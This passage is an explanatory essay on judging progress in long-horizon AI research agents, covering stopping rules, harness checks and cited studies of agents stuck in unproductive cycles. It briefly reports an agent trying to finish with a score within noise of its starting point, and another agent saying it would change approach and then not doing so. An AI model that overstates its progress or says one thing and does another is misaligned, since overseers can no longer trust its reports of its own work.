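In week 5, the first agent adds a holiday calendar and the error falls to 6%. A rule that requires a lower error within four weeks would stop this agent just before its success. The same rule might let the second agent continue because of the 7.9%, although the first agent's work in week 1 shows that such a difference means nothing. *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026) describes an external program that guarded against a related mistake by making an agent continue when it tried to finish with a score within noise of the starting point.

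A harness could distinguish the two agents by asking each to list the possible causes of the error at the start. The first agent's list might contain too little data, inaccurate weather forecasts and unusual days, and its experiments rule out the first two by week 3. A separate process could rerun those experiments to check the results. Ruling out causes is still weaker evidence of progress than a lower error, because the agent might list causes that are easy to dismiss, the real cause might not be on the list, and a rerun can confirm the agent's numbers but not its conclusions. The harness would therefore still need a deadline for reducing the error.

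A flat measure is hard to interpret, as results from real research agents show. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) gave six agents 100 steps on each of 18 machine-learning problems. The agent with the best average result also took the longest to make its first improvement, about 16 steps on average, compared with nine for the runner-up. Across all runs, however, an earlier first improvement tended to go with a better final result. A slow start is therefore a warning sign, but too weak to justify stopping a run.

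Measuring every result doesn't prevent unproductive cycling either, because a measurement can show that a change is useless without supplying a better idea. Safdar and Saadeldin (2026), in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, let an agent work on the design of an image-recognition model for ten weeks and keep only the changes that improved its accuracy. In one stretch, only six of 29 experiments helped, by an average of 0.17 percentage points. The stretch ended when the researchers gave the agent access to scientific papers and encouraged larger changes to the code. Near the end of the project, the agent repeatedly wrote that it should try a fundamentally different approach, and then proposed another small variation. *Fork-and-Flush* (2026) also reports that research agents with external feedback settle into "idea basins", where they keep exploring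 one group of related ideas.

Zou and colleagues designed their own agent to change its search method when its score plateaued. It began by building only on its best version so far. When its score stopped improving for a set number of steps, it began to develop several earlier versions in parallel. Its average improvement was 0.208 on their scale, compared with 0.193 for the best of the other six agents. The difference is small, but changing the search method suits a measure that can't distinguish a difficult problem from a stuck agent, because a false alarm changes how the agent searches without ending its work.
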